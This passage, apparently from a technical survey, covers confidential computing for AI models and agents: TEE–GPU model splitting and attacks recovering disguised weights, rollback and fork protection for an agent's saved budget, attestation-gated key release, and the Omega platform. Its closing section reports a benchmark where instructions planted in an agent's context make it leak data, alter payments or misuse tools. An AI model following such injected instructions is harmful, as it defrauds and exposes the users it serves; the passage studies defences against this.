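The paper's own system, TEESlice, separates the private part before training. The developer leaves the public model unchanged as a backbone and trains extra layers, called slices, on the private data. Pruning during training keeps the slices small. The GPU runs the backbone, the TEE runs the slices, and one-time masks and Freivalds' test protect data passing between the two. *TEESlice* (2024), a later paper, develops the same design to defend against attackers who have the public model.

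In TEESlice, a few small layers hold all the private information because only those layers are trained on the private data. This is much less certain for a model that was fine-tuned in the normal way and divided afterwards. TEESlice also requires the developer to train the model specially, and it is of little use to a company that trained its whole model from scratch and considers all of it secret.

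### Disguising the weights

The alternative is to give the GPU all the weights in disguised form. The TEE might shuffle a matrix's columns and multiply each by a secret number, then undo both changes in the result. This takes little compute, but it doesn't change each column's direction as a vector. Fine-tuning a public model changes these directions only slightly, so an attacker can match each disguised column to its counterpart in the public model. *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper, demonstrated this attack on five widely adopted defences and proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak.

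ArrowCloak replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is a secret vector that all the columns share, and then shuffles the columns. Every column now points in a new direction. Sharing v keeps the correction cheap, because the TEE has to multiply the input by only one extra vector.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Every column contains a multiple of the same vector v, and standard linear algebra can find and remove this common component. They recovered at least 99.92% of the column positions in six tests. Their reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5% of inputs. When they masked the columns with a combination of 512 shared vectors, agreement fell to 48%, but they still recovered 99.98% of the positions. This masking also required more correction by the TEE.

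The attack needs the public model from which the developer started, and Liu and colleagues tried it on fairly small models such as BERT and GPT-2. They also found a fault in ArrowCloak's security argument, which appeals to Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. ArrowCloak's designers rewrote their equation to resemble that problem, but they didn't show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors, which a proof would require.

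*Amulet* (2025) disguises both the inputs and the weights. The TEE multiplies the input by secret matrices on both sides and does the same to the weights, choosing the matrices so that the inner pair cancels when the GPU multiplies the two. The TEE then removes the outer pair from the result. Neither of the 2026 attacks described here targets this scheme.

### Ten masks for every request

Saini and colleagues attacked a shortcut in the masking. TransLinkGuard, one of the systems they studied, stores shuffled weights on the device and keeps their order secret in the TEE. Before sending data to the GPU, the TEE puts the data in the matching order and adds a mask so that an observer cannot work out the order from the data. As in Slalom, the TEE then needs the product of the mask and the weight matrix.

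For LLaMA-3 8B, computing this product from scratch takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. The shortcut is to prepare a small set of masks (for example, ten) and their products, then make each new mask by adding the prepared masks together in random proportions. The new mask's product is the same combination of the stored products, which takes 0.23 milliseconds to compute.

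Each mask is different, but all of them are mixtures of the same ten vectors, so this is in effect the reuse of r with ten vectors instead of one. The masks lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of the 14,336-dimensional data space. After seeing slightly more than ten masked messages, an attacker can identify that subspace, filter it out of later messages and recover the secret order.

Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about 6.2 minutes with a single-threaded program. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion parameters took about 101 minutes. The attack does not depend on a public starting model or on any flaw in the TEE.

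Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of the protocol. They also added the shortcut to TransLinkGuard themselves, arguing that TransLinkGuard would be too slow for large models without it. The result is therefore evidence against the shortcut more than against any particular product.

Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, check the GPU's work by mixing test inputs with known outputs into the real data. Their published designs use the shortcut of building every test input from ten prepared ones. An attacker who has learned the pattern can return correct outputs for the test inputs and falsify all the others. Slalom's test avoids this because its secret vector never leaves the enclave.

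Saini and colleagues found no fix that was both effective and fast. Preparing more masks makes the attack take longer, and mixing a random selection of them means the attacker needs more messages, but neither stops the attack. Fresh masks do prevent it, but they made the system 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

Preparing one-time masks during quiet periods, as Slalom does, would also be safe. But preparing them takes two seconds or more per token, so a 1,000-token answer would use up over 37 minutes of preparation.

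### A whole model in TrustZone

TZ-LLM, the system mentioned earlier that decrypts each layer during the forward pass, avoids splitting the model. TrustZone's memory is small mainly because the device's software reserves it at startup (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *TZ-LLM*, 2025). A large permanent reservation would leave too little memory for other apps, so TZ-LLM instead borrows memory from the main operating system when a request arrives and returns it afterwards.

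Loading an eight-billion-parameter model into protected memory without optimization delays its start by 11.6 seconds, because the device has to free the memory, read the weights from flash storage and decrypt them. TZ-LLM reduces this delay by preparing later layers while the processor works on earlier ones, and it can also keep some of the early layers in protected memory between requests.

The full driver for the device's neural processing unit (NPU), a small accelerator for AI models, has about 60,000 lines of code. Running it inside TrustZone would add all of them to the trusted computing base. TZ-LLM puts only about 1,000 lines there, enough to start a job and collect its result. The ordinary driver still schedules jobs, and the protected part checks that the ordinary driver has not repeated or reordered them. During a protected job, the hardware blocks the main operating system's access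 to the NPU.

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, stored at eight bits per weight, on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. TZ-LLM took 5 to 28% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loads its weights from flash for each request, and it generated later tokens 1 to 5% more slowly. It took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token as a system with all its weights already in memory. This difference was greatest for short prompts and was 13 to 19% for prompts of 512 tokens.

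These results come from a development board, and a phone running other apps that also need memory might behave differently. Still, they suggest that a TEE with access to an accelerator can protect every weight with far less overhead than masking.

### The remaining uses of splitting

Splitting a language model is hard to justify on a server with a confidential GPU. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the shielded LLaMA-3 8B produced 18 tokens a second even with the insecure shortcut, compared with 240 for the unprotected model, a loss of more than 92%. In the benchmarks above, the worst loss on a confidential GPU was a little over half, with unpatched software.

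The case for splitting a model is stronger when the weights are public and the user mainly wants correct answers. Chen and colleagues have in mind small third-party data centres with a mixture of cheaper GPUs. VeriAttn works with any GPU and took about a hundredth as long as a purely cryptographic proof. A split that uses Freivalds' test also removes the GPU's maker from the trusted computing base, which may matter to users who do not want to rely on NVIDIA's closed firmware, though they still have to trust the CPU's maker.

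Blinding with fresh masks remains an option for small networks that receive occasional requests and have time to prepare between them.

For secret weights on a customer's device, keeping the whole model in the TEE is safer where the accelerator allows it. Wang and colleagues note that mobile devices do not yet offer confidential virtual machines, which leaves TrustZone. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, and TZ-LLM's threat model excludes physical attacks on it. This is a serious gap because the person most likely to want the weights owns the device and can open it.

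## Protecting keys and saved memory

A TEE loses the contents of its protected memory when the machine restarts, so an agent that has to remember anything must write it to storage that the operator controls. The saved data may include notes from earlier sessions, the agent's remaining budget and the model's adapters. A service can avoid using this storage by keeping no state between requests, but an agent with a long task usually cannot.

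The usual protection is sealing, in which a program encrypts data so that only a TEE with a given identity can decrypt them later. The key can come from the processor, which derives it from the software's measurement, or from a remote service that releases it after attestation. If the program uses AES-GCM, the operator cannot read the file, and any change to it makes decryption fail. But an older file passes the same check, and nothing in it shows that a newer version exists. Restoring an old but genuine copy of a system's saved state is called a rollback. Sealing provides secrecy and integrity, but it does not guarantee freshness, which means that the state is the latest version.

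### Spending the same budget twice

Suppose a company gives an agent a limit of 1,000 dollars.

1. The agent seals a file that says 1,000 dollars are left. The operator keeps a copy.
2. The agent pays an invoice for 800 dollars and seals a new file that says 200 are left.
3. The operator stops the virtual machine, puts the first file back on the disk and starts the same software again.
4. The software attests, unseals the file, reads that 1,000 dollars are left and pays another 800.

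The agent has now spent 1,600 dollars. Both attestations are valid because the firmware, code and weights are the same each time. The nonce shows that the second quote is recent, but it doesn't show how old the file is.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains why the restart matters. A running program can keep a hash of its latest file in protected memory and use it to detect a substitution. A crash erases that hash, so the restarted program cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash. In the paper's example, a program blocks an account after ten wrong PINs and stores the number of attempts on disk, so an operator who keeps restoring an earlier copy of that file can guess indefinitely.

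The operator may not even need an old file. If the agent pays first and saves afterwards, and crashes between the two steps, the latest genuine file on disk still shows a balance of 1,000 dollars. The agent has to save the new balance, wait until it is safely stored, and only then pay. If it crashes after saving, the file shows 800 dollars as spent even though the payment may not have gone through, so the agent also needs a payment reference to check with the bank.

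### Numbering the saved versions

A monotonic counter is a protected number that can only increase. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how most protective systems use one. The program hashes each saved object and combines the hashes into one digest, D. It then joins D to the counter's value, c, and signs

Hash(D ‖ c).

When the program loads the state, it checks the signature, compares c with the counter's current value and checks the data against D. In the example, the first file contains the number 7 and the second contains 8. The counter is at 8 when the operator restores the first file, so the agent does not start from it.

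Saving the file and raising the counter are separate steps, and the program can crash between them. If it raises the counter first and then crashes, the disk still holds file 7 but the counter is at 8. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that the program may then report an attack even though the server is honest.

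Saving the file before raising the counter avoids the false alarm, but it lets the operator swap in a different file with the same number. Suppose the agent prepares a 100-dollar payment and saves a file 8 that says 900 dollars are left, and the operator crashes it before the counter moves. The agent restarts from file 7, prepares the 800-dollar payment instead, saves another file 8 that says 200 are left, raises the counter and pays. The operator then crashes it again and supplies the first file 8. Its number matches the counter, so the agent accepts it and uses a balance of 900 dollars instead of 200. A trusted store that keeps the hash of the latest state as well as its number prevents this.

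*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes how PALÆMON, a service that manages secrets, avoids raising a counter at each update. PALÆMON starts only if the version number in its database equals the counter, then raises the counter once before it accepts requests. The version number stays lower than the counter until an orderly shutdown makes them equal again. After a crash they still differ, so PALÆMON will not restart without help.

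### Where to find a counter

Early SGX processors had monotonic counters, but TDX and AMD's SEV do not, as Burke and colleagues note. A confidential virtual machine therefore needs a counter from another source, such as a TPM, an HSM or a service on other machines.

The TPM 2.0 specification includes counters in the chip's permanent memory. Deleting a counter and creating it again does not lower its value, because a new counter starts above every earlier one on that chip. The virtual machine still has to confirm that it is talking to the same chip as before. A software TPM does not solve the problem by itself, because its saved state is a file. An operator who restores an old copy of that file also restores the old count of failed login attempts, so one of the two remedies in *SvTPM* (2019) moves that count into a hardware counter.

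Hardware counters are slow and wear out. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storage system for confidential virtual machines, reports that an SGX counter has a delay of 60 to 250 milliseconds and wears out in days. According to *CRISP* (2024), TPM counters have similar problems. CRISP instead uses newer embedded memory cards' replay-protected block, which is faster and lasts much longer.

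### Counters and logs on other machines

ROTE (2017) replaces the hardware counter with SGX enclaves on several servers, which keep one another's counters. Nimble (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) keeps a replicated log with a signed entry for each new state.

Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing*, combine both ideas in ShieldFS. Their design extends ZFS, an existing file system, and most of them work at Microsoft. ZFS first writes urgent changes to a log. ShieldFS links the blocks of that log in a hash chain,

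hₖ = Hash(hₖ₋₁ ‖ Bₖ),

where Bₖ is the new block and hₖ₋₁ is the hash value after the previous one. As with a TPM register, the last value changes if the operator alters, drops or swaps blocks in the middle.

If the operator cuts off the last ten blocks of a chain, the rest is still a valid chain, so the chain alone does not reveal the loss. Detecting it requires a record of the latest value kept outside the operator's control. ShieldFS keeps this record in a registry that runs in TEEs on several machines.

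1. The file system writes the new block to disk and calculates the new hash value.
2. It sends the value and the block's number to the registry over an authenticated connection.
3. The registry checks that the number has increased, stores the value on a majority of its machines and confirms.
4. Only now does the file system tell the agent that the save is complete.

After a restart, the file system fetches the latest value, recalculates the chain from disk and stops if the result doesn't match. The registry can keep working after losing one machine out of three, or two out of five, because any two majorities share at least one machine that has received the latest value. It needs 216 bytes for each file system, so one gigabyte is enough for about five million file systems. The witness receives hash values and the times of saves but no content, and the company that owns the agent could run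 its own witness.

Giantsidi and colleagues wrote a tool that tampers with the log and recalculates ordinary checksums to match. Plain ZFS did not detect reordered, dropped or added blocks. ShieldFS detected all 63 attacks they tried. The tool had earlier shown that a prototype did not detect a rewritten first block.

### Comparing the delays with an agent's pace

Published tests use databases and mail servers, not agents. The agent in the first section takes a step every two seconds, so it needs one update every two seconds if it saves after each step. The table compares each mechanism with that rate.

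| Keeper of the latest version | Time per update | Share of a two-second step |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter (Sommer and colleagues) | 60–250 ms | 3–12.5% |
| Nimble with Microsoft's Azure Table storage (Angel and colleagues) | 30 ms | 1.5% |
| Nimble (Giantsidi and colleagues) | 2.5 ms | 0.13% |
| ROTE (Giantsidi and colleagues) | 2 ms | 0.1% |
| ShieldFS registry (Giantsidi and colleagues) | 0.68 ms | 0.03% |

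The two figures for Nimble probably differ because one includes writing to permanent cloud storage. The 0.68-millisecond figure probably comes from ordinary virtual machines, since copying a value between registry machines took 0.5 to 0.9 milliseconds on confidential virtual machines. Any of the replicated services is still fast enough for one agent.

Capacity matters more when many agents share a counter or service. An SGX counter that takes 100 milliseconds per update can serve 20 such agents. When Chu and colleagues tested Nimble with the Hadoop file system, logging each write separately, it handled fewer than 100 writes a second, too few for 200 agents. The ShieldFS registry accepted 5,000 updates a second without slowing down, enough for 10,000 agents.

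Batching reduces the load but gives the operator a chance to undo recent writes. Sommer and colleagues group writes into epochs and contact the outside counter once per epoch. With a simulated network delay of five milliseconds, contacting the counter at every operation made their workloads 7.3 to 9.7% slower. Epochs of about 280 milliseconds reduced the slowdown to roughly 2.5% for files and logs. A crash can erase one unconfirmed epoch, or two in the faster mode. That loss is acceptable for an agent's notes, which it can write again, but a payment should wait for confirmation.

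When the registry is unreachable, ShieldFS can still perform writes that need no confirmation, but it cannot complete a forced save or open a file system on a new machine. An agent that spends money would have to stop paying until the connection returned, so an operator can block its payments by cutting the network.

Detecting a rollback also doesn't bring back the missing file. Chu and colleagues call a system rollback-resistant only if it can recover and continue. Their design, Rollbaccine, sends every disk write to a second confidential machine. It slowed most applications by no more than 19%, but a simulated mail server, which forces a save every few operations, lost 71% of its throughput. After a simulated attack on a 600-gigabyte disk, recovery took about 8 to 18 minutes, much of it spent checking the disk.

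### Two copies from one state

An operator can also start two virtual machines from the latest file, which security researchers call a fork. Each copy of the agent starts with the correct balance of 200 dollars, so together they could spend 400.

To prevent two copies of an agent from both continuing from the same saved version, the trusted store has to accept an update only if it follows from the latest version. If both copies start from version 8 and the first replaces it with version 9, the store rejects the second copy's attempt to replace version 8. A counter that adds one on every request would let both copies continue, because the first would raise it from 8 to 9 and the second from 9 to 10.

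The ShieldFS registry allows one active session for each file system, and a new session ends the old one. This lets a replacement machine take over after a crash. But the old copy of the agent keeps running with its state in memory and detects the loss of its session only when it next contacts the registry. The agent must therefore register each payment before making it. Both copies could still perform actions that need no save, such as reading a document and sending a summary, for some time.

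### Restores and moves to another machine

Strict counters also block restores that the owner wants, for example after a poisoned note has entered an agent's memory. In Burke and colleagues' system, an administrator has to declare the restore. A separate trusted program checks it against a policy, records who ordered it and why, and seals the old content as a new version, so the version number still increases. For example, version 12 might contain the notes from version 9.

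The list of versions available for restoring needs the same protection. Otherwise, the operator could show the administrator an old signed list that still includes a version the company has since withdrawn. Burke and colleagues tested their system on software releases, where it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of long ones.

The company may restore the agent's notes from last week, but it should not restore the old budget with them, because the 800 dollars spent since then are still gone. The agent therefore has to store its balance separately from its notes, much as *SvTPM* separates the count of failed logins from the rest of a software TPM's state.

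An agent is hard to move to another machine if the counter is in the old one. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that such a move needs a trusted third party. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) instead proposes transferring the old counter's value with the program's state and adding it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero.

An owner who uses an outside counter service can coordinate the move to a new machine. In Sommer and colleagues' procedure, the old machine saves its last epoch and shuts down. The owner's trusted party then replaces the old machine's entry in the counter service with an entry for the new machine, keeping the same expected state. The new machine attests, receives the storage key and resumes if the disk matches the entry. The move requires a pause because the system does not support moving a running machine.

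### Putting the limit in a hardware security module

The company could also move the budget itself out of the agent's reach. Suppose an HSM holds the key that signs payment orders. After a program proves its identity with a password or certificate and sends data, the HSM returns a signature. The HSM's administrators can set which callers may use a key and for which operations. They can also set how many people must approve a change to these rules.

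Ordinary HSM rules do not check the contents of a payment, such as its amount or payee. Programs often send the HSM only the hash of a document to sign, and the HSM can't work out the amount from a hash. Some makers, including Entrust and Thales, let customers load their own signed code into certain HSMs. This code could receive the complete payment order, check the amount and payee against the company's rules, and then calculate the hash and sign it.

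- For a limit on the amount, the HSM keeps a running total. After the first payment the total is 800 dollars. A second payment would raise it to 1,600, so the HSM refuses, whatever balance the agent has read from its file.
- A limit on the rate, such as five payments an hour, requires a clock that the operator cannot set.
- An approval rule could require an employee's signature on any order above 500 dollars. The signature must cover that exact order, or the agent could reuse it for another.

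An agent could avoid the approval rule by splitting a 600-dollar payment in two, so the threshold should apply to the total for each payee. A company that installs two HSMs with separate totals doubles its limit. Restoring an HSM from a backup could roll it back to an old total.

An approval rule in an HSM is not part of the agent's memory, so the note from the first section, which waived second approvals for the usual supplier, cannot weaken it. But if a forged email persuades the agent to pay 200 dollars into a criminal's account, the HSM signs the request, because it comes from the right caller, has the right form and is within the limit. Checking the caller's attestation first would not help, because a manipulated agent still runs the approved code.

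A list of approved payees would block that payment, but not one based on a false invoice in a listed payee's name. The HSM also couldn't run a second large model to check the request, because it has far too little memory and computing power. Even a model that fit could only estimate whether the request was genuine.

### Releasing a key only after attestation

Encrypted weights and memory both need a key, and the key cannot be stored on the operator's disk beside them. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, the company behind C8s, describes the usual solution through the case of a developer who wants to license a model to a customer to run on their own machines, without letting them copy it.

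1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted files.
2. The developer gives the key to a key broker, a program in its own confidential virtual machine, together with a policy that names the permitted software.
3. The model server starts in a confidential virtual machine at the customer's site and sends its attestation to the broker.
4. The broker compares the attestation with the policy and, if they match, sends the key.
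5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the server loads them.

If the customer starts different software, or the same software with different start-up options, it gets the encrypted files but no key. The options matter because one might, for example, make the server write the weights to another disk.

The broker can encrypt the key for the attested machine the same way the hospital encrypted its notes in the first section. Sommer and colleagues' system does this, and over a local network the exchange took 188 milliseconds on the virtual machine and 87 milliseconds on the owner's side. The machine's private key disappears at shutdown, so every restart requires a new attestation.

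Protecting keys is harder in C8s because one confidential virtual machine runs many programs that its launch measurements do not cover. A broker that relied on these measurements alone would give any program on the machine the keys of any other. Confidential AI therefore had to add each program's identity to the attestation, and it could not take that identity from the cluster's management software because the operator controls that software.

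After the broker releases the key, the developer depends on the approved code to keep the key and the weights inside the trusted execution environment. The broker can refuse the next request but cannot take back a key it has already sent.

The same five steps would not stop the rollback of the agent's memory in the spending example. The restarted agent runs the right software, so the broker would correctly send it the key to the old file. The broker must also supply the number and hash of the latest state, or tell the agent where to get them, and end the session of any earlier copy. Sommer and colleagues send the details of the counter service with the storage key for this purpose.

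### When the software changes

A security patch changes the server's measurement. If the processor derives the sealing key from the exact measurement, the patched server gets a different key and cannot read the agent's memory. The old version could check the new version's attestation, then decrypt the memory and pass it on, but this requires running the old version once more, perhaps with the flaw the patch fixes.

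SGX can instead tie the key to the developer who signed the program. A newer version can then derive an older version's keys, but not the reverse. The data owner has to trust everything that developer signs for that product, including future versions.

A key broker gives the owner more control. The owner adds the new measurement to the policy, the new version attests and receives the key, and the owner removes the old measurement. If the owner forgets the last step, the operator can start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the known flaw. The old version may also have leaked the key already, so the new one should re-encrypt the memory with a new key. The policy needs rollback protection too, because restoring an earlier policy would allow the old version again. PALÆMON applies its counter to its own database for this reason.

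Whoever controls the policy also controls updates. In the licensing example, if the customer installs a patched server before the developer approves its measurement, the model will not load.

The policy must also leave out anything the agent changes as it works. In the first section, saving one line changed the register from R₃ to R₄. If the restarted software measured the memory file before requesting the memory key, a broker that released the key only for R₃ would lock the agent out after its first note. The policy can require approved firmware, code and weights, while the counter service stores the hash of the latest memory. Adapters and tools are harder to classify, because an agent may add them during a task and they can change its behaviour as much as new code would.

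## Prototype platforms for agents whose parts change

A platform can handle adapters, tools and policies that arrive during a task by hashing each new part and storing the hash for reuse. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research prototype that does this and runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. In the paper's main example, a company has one agent that checks employees' financial records and another that finds documents for the first. The company wrote the agents' code and trained an adapter, but a second company supplies the model, others supply tools, and a cloud operator runs the machines.

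### The case against one virtual machine per agent

Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, because the processor would keep the agents apart and each would have its own attestation. Bodea and colleagues argue that this is too slow and wasteful for a cloud service. On their server, a confidential virtual machine took 18.12 seconds to boot, compared with about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one. AMD's SEV-SNP also allows only about 500 confidential virtual machines on one host, and an agent waiting for a reply still takes up one of them.

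They simulated the effect on a large service using the arrival times and prompt lengths of about a million requests, taken from 12 hours of a public record of language model requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They assigned each request at random to one of 10,000 agents and spread the load over 64 servers, each able to keep 500 agents loaded. With one confidential virtual machine per agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers, which isolate programs that share one operating system. One request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds, 22.5 times as long as with containers.

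That last figure depends heavily on the boot time. The simulated servers had 32,000 places for 10,000 agents, so an agent could usually stay loaded after its first boot. But every agent had to boot at least once, and 10,000 first boots are 1% of a million requests. Other systems boot much faster than 18 seconds. *Reducio* (2026) lists 6.8 seconds for a confidential virtual machine under Kata, which runs containers in small virtual machines, and about a third of a second for two stripped-down designs. These figures come from different set-ups, but the simulated gap would probably be much smaller with a stripped-down design.

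An operator can also boot machines before anyone needs them, or keep used ones running. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes both practices, but confidential virtual machines cannot share identical memory pages, so it notes that waiting machines use a lot of memory. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, Omega needed less than a tenth of the memory of separate confidential virtual machines and 1.54 gibibytes more than containers. Their test agents ran an empty loop, so operating systems used almost all the memory. Agents with large contexts would benefit less. Even so, memory use and the 500-machine limit are better reasons to share a virtual machine than boot time is.

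### Three privilege levels inside one machine

SEV-SNP lets software divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, of which level 0 is the most powerful. The processor keeps a table of which levels may use each memory page and checks it at every access. Omega's design uses three levels:

- At level 0, a small program called the trusted monitor sets the page permissions of the other levels and runs a software TPM.
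- At level 1, the platform software controls the disk, the network and the GPU. An orchestrator, also at this level, starts agents and checks what they try to do.
- At level 2, the agents run, along with the service that holds the model.

Each agent runs in what Bodea and colleagues call a trustlet, an isolated process with its own address space and no direct access to the network or disk. To send a message or save a note, the agent must go through level 1. An agent that breaks out of its process still cannot alter the TPM's record, because the processor blocks its access to level 0.

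All the agents run at privilege level 2, so the platform software at level 1 separates them through the page tables it sets up for each agent. An attacker who takes over level 1 can therefore reach every agent in the machine, whereas a similar break-in with separate virtual machines would expose only one. Each agent's trusted computing base is also large because it includes all of level 1, which in the prototype consists of Linux and an orchestrator written in Python.

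Agents share a service that keeps one model on a confidential GPU, combines their requests into batches and applies each agent's adapter. The service runs as its own trustlet, so the agents cannot read the weights. Prompts and answers pass through shared memory inside the virtual machine and need no encryption there. Sharing the model this way takes fewer GPUs than NVIDIA's own partitioning, which splits one GPU into at most seven parts. But, as on any server that batches requests, only software keeps the companies' prompts apart.

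### Attesting only what is new

Bodea and colleagues call their protocol differential attestation, because each report adds only the hashes that have changed. It works as follows.

1. As the virtual machine launches, the hardware measures the trusted monitor. The monitor then loads the virtual firmware, which loads the platform software. The software TPM records a hash of each, and the boot stops if a hash differs from the reference value stored in the monitor.
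2. The platform attests the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it.
3. A new user sends a nonce. The platform creates a key pair and requests a CPU report that contains the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of the GPU's report, which binds the two devices together.
4. The user checks the reports and completes a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The resulting key encrypts all of the user's later requests, and the user does not have to repeat the first four steps.
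5. When somebody first uses an application, the platform fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry. It hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
6. For each request, the user sends the input, a policy and a new nonce. When the agent has finished, the platform hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored hashes in a new report.

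The user receives the CPU and GPU reports, the TPM's values and the public key once. With every result come the new report and the part of the platform's activity log that concerns the task. The user can then check that:

- the nonce, input and policy in the report are the ones they sent;
- the result matches its hash;
- the code, model, adapters and provider's policy match their reference values.

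Over 100 runs, attestation took an average of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent, and about 0.2 for the input and output together. Ten requests would take 257 seconds if the platform repeated every attestation each time, and 27.5 seconds if it reused the stored hashes.

The 15.6 seconds is one of the few published timings of weight hashing, but Bodea and colleagues do not name the model they used in this test. If it was the eight-billion-parameter model from their other tests, whose file is about 8.5 gigabytes, the software hashed only about half a gigabyte per second. At that rate, hashing the 140-gigabyte file from the first section would take more than four minutes instead of the 70 seconds estimated there.

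Separate hashes avoid part of the problem with the single register in the first section, whose whole value changed with every addition. In Omega, a new adapter adds one hash and leaves the others valid, so the verifier needs one new reference value, which whoever trained the adapter can supply. Bodea and colleagues do not list saved memory among the items in the report, so the measurements would still not reveal the line about second approvals. The user might notice the line's effect in the agent's result or in the log.

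The researchers also analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of a mathematical model of a protocol or finds attacks on it. The attacker in the model can read, change and drop any network message but cannot break the encryption. Tamarin proved that a user who accepts the platform's attestation shares a secret key with a genuine Omega platform. It also proved that when a user accepts a differential report, such a platform computed the result with the requested components, and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the result. These proofs assume that CPU and GPU attestation work and that the connection to the registry is secure. They apply to the design of the messages, so a bug in Omega's code could still break these guarantees.

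### Memory and rules for tool calls

An agent's working context stays in the virtual machine's protected memory. Omega stores long-term memory in an encrypted log for each application on the operator's disk. The platform adds a number from a trusted monotonic counter to every entry, and checks the entry's integrity and number when an agent reads it back. The software bypasses the operating system's normal disk path, because an ordinary confidential virtual machine reached only 207,000 small writes a second, compared with 285,000 for a similar bypass without a virtual machine. The difference hardly matters for agents' notes, since 207,000 writes a second would let more than 400,000 agents each save once every two seconds. The counter is much more likely to limit the speed. Bodea and colleagues cite several existing counter designs, including ROTE, but report no benchmark of saving an entry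 with a counter.

Omega also checks every message an agent sends to a tool or to another agent. Tools and agents use two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for other agents, so the orchestrator can find the recipient, the function and its arguments in each message. The agent's provider writes a policy with blanks, and the user fills in the values. For the invoice agent, a policy could look like this:

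allow if endpointIs("bank") ∧ functionIs("pay") ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 500) ∧ le(numCalls("pay"), 1)

Here ∧ means "and", and le means "at most". The agent may make one payment of up to 500 dollars through the bank's server. Adding the condition userAllows("pay") would make the orchestrator ask the user first. The orchestrator holds the policy, so neither the agent nor a note in the agent's memory can change it.

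Attestation does not reveal mistakes in a policy. If the author misspells "pay" in the last condition, the orchestrator counts calls to a nonexistent function, so the count stays at zero and the limit never applies. The user's report will still contain the correct hash of this policy. A payment on a forged invoice also passes if it meets every condition, as with the hardware security module in the previous section.

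### Speed tests without the privilege levels

The prototype does not yet implement the separation into privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues ran all their tests without it or the checked boot from step 1. Their results therefore apply to a confidential virtual machine in which ordinary software keeps the agents apart.

The evaluation compared Omega with three other ways to run the same agents, using a server with two 96-core AMD processors and an H100. The start-up times for containers and Omega in the table are calculated from the reported ratios.

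| | Containers | Ordinary virtual machines | One confidential virtual machine per agent | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's confidential mode | Off | Off | On | On |
| Time to start an agent | 0.03 s | 6.5 s | 18.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Time to first token | 20 ms | 23 ms | 32 ms | 31 ms |

The tests of complete tasks used WebArena, a set of 811 prompts that ask an agent to shop, post messages or manage an account on copies of real websites. Two of the six sites were left out for technical reasons. Omega took 5 to 20% less time per turn than separate confidential virtual machines, 7% more than ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than containers. These times include start-up but exclude the hashing for attestation. Omega's faster start matters less as a task gets longer, so an agent that runs for hours would gain little from it.

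Messages between two agents arrived three to seven times faster in Omega than over a web connection, because Omega sent them through shared memory. Bodea and colleagues claim in their introduction that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems and makes communication more than ten times faster than with separate machines, but their results don't fully support either claim. They also report that the GPU's confidential mode reduced throughput by less than 3%, but they tested it with only one request a second, and such losses tend to be small under light loads.

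The researchers used a separate benchmark to estimate the overhead that the missing privilege levels would add. One switch between levels took about 0.01 milliseconds, and each request from an agent to the platform needs two. The switches would add little more than a millisecond to their longest tasks, which had 31 turns. This estimate counts only calls to Omega's interface. There would be many more switches if an agent's ordinary requests to the operating system, for memory or files, also had to cross levels.

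### The tool-security benchmark

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. They wrote five attacks of their own, each with 20 user prompts, and planted a malicious instruction in the agent's context. In one attack, the user asks the agent to transfer 125 dollars, and the planted instruction is to add 1,000. Mock tools recorded whether the agent had done something harmful. The table gives averages over ten runs with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

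| Attack | Succeeded without a policy | Succeeded with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Open a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Change a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The zeros show that the orchestrator applied the rules correctly and that the agent could not get around them. They don't show how many attacks would get past a policy that a company had written in advance, because the researchers wrote each policy knowing which attack it had to block. For example, a list of permitted email addresses that leaves out the attacker's will always block the attacker's email. The payment attack fails only if the user reads the confirmation request and notices the wrong amount.

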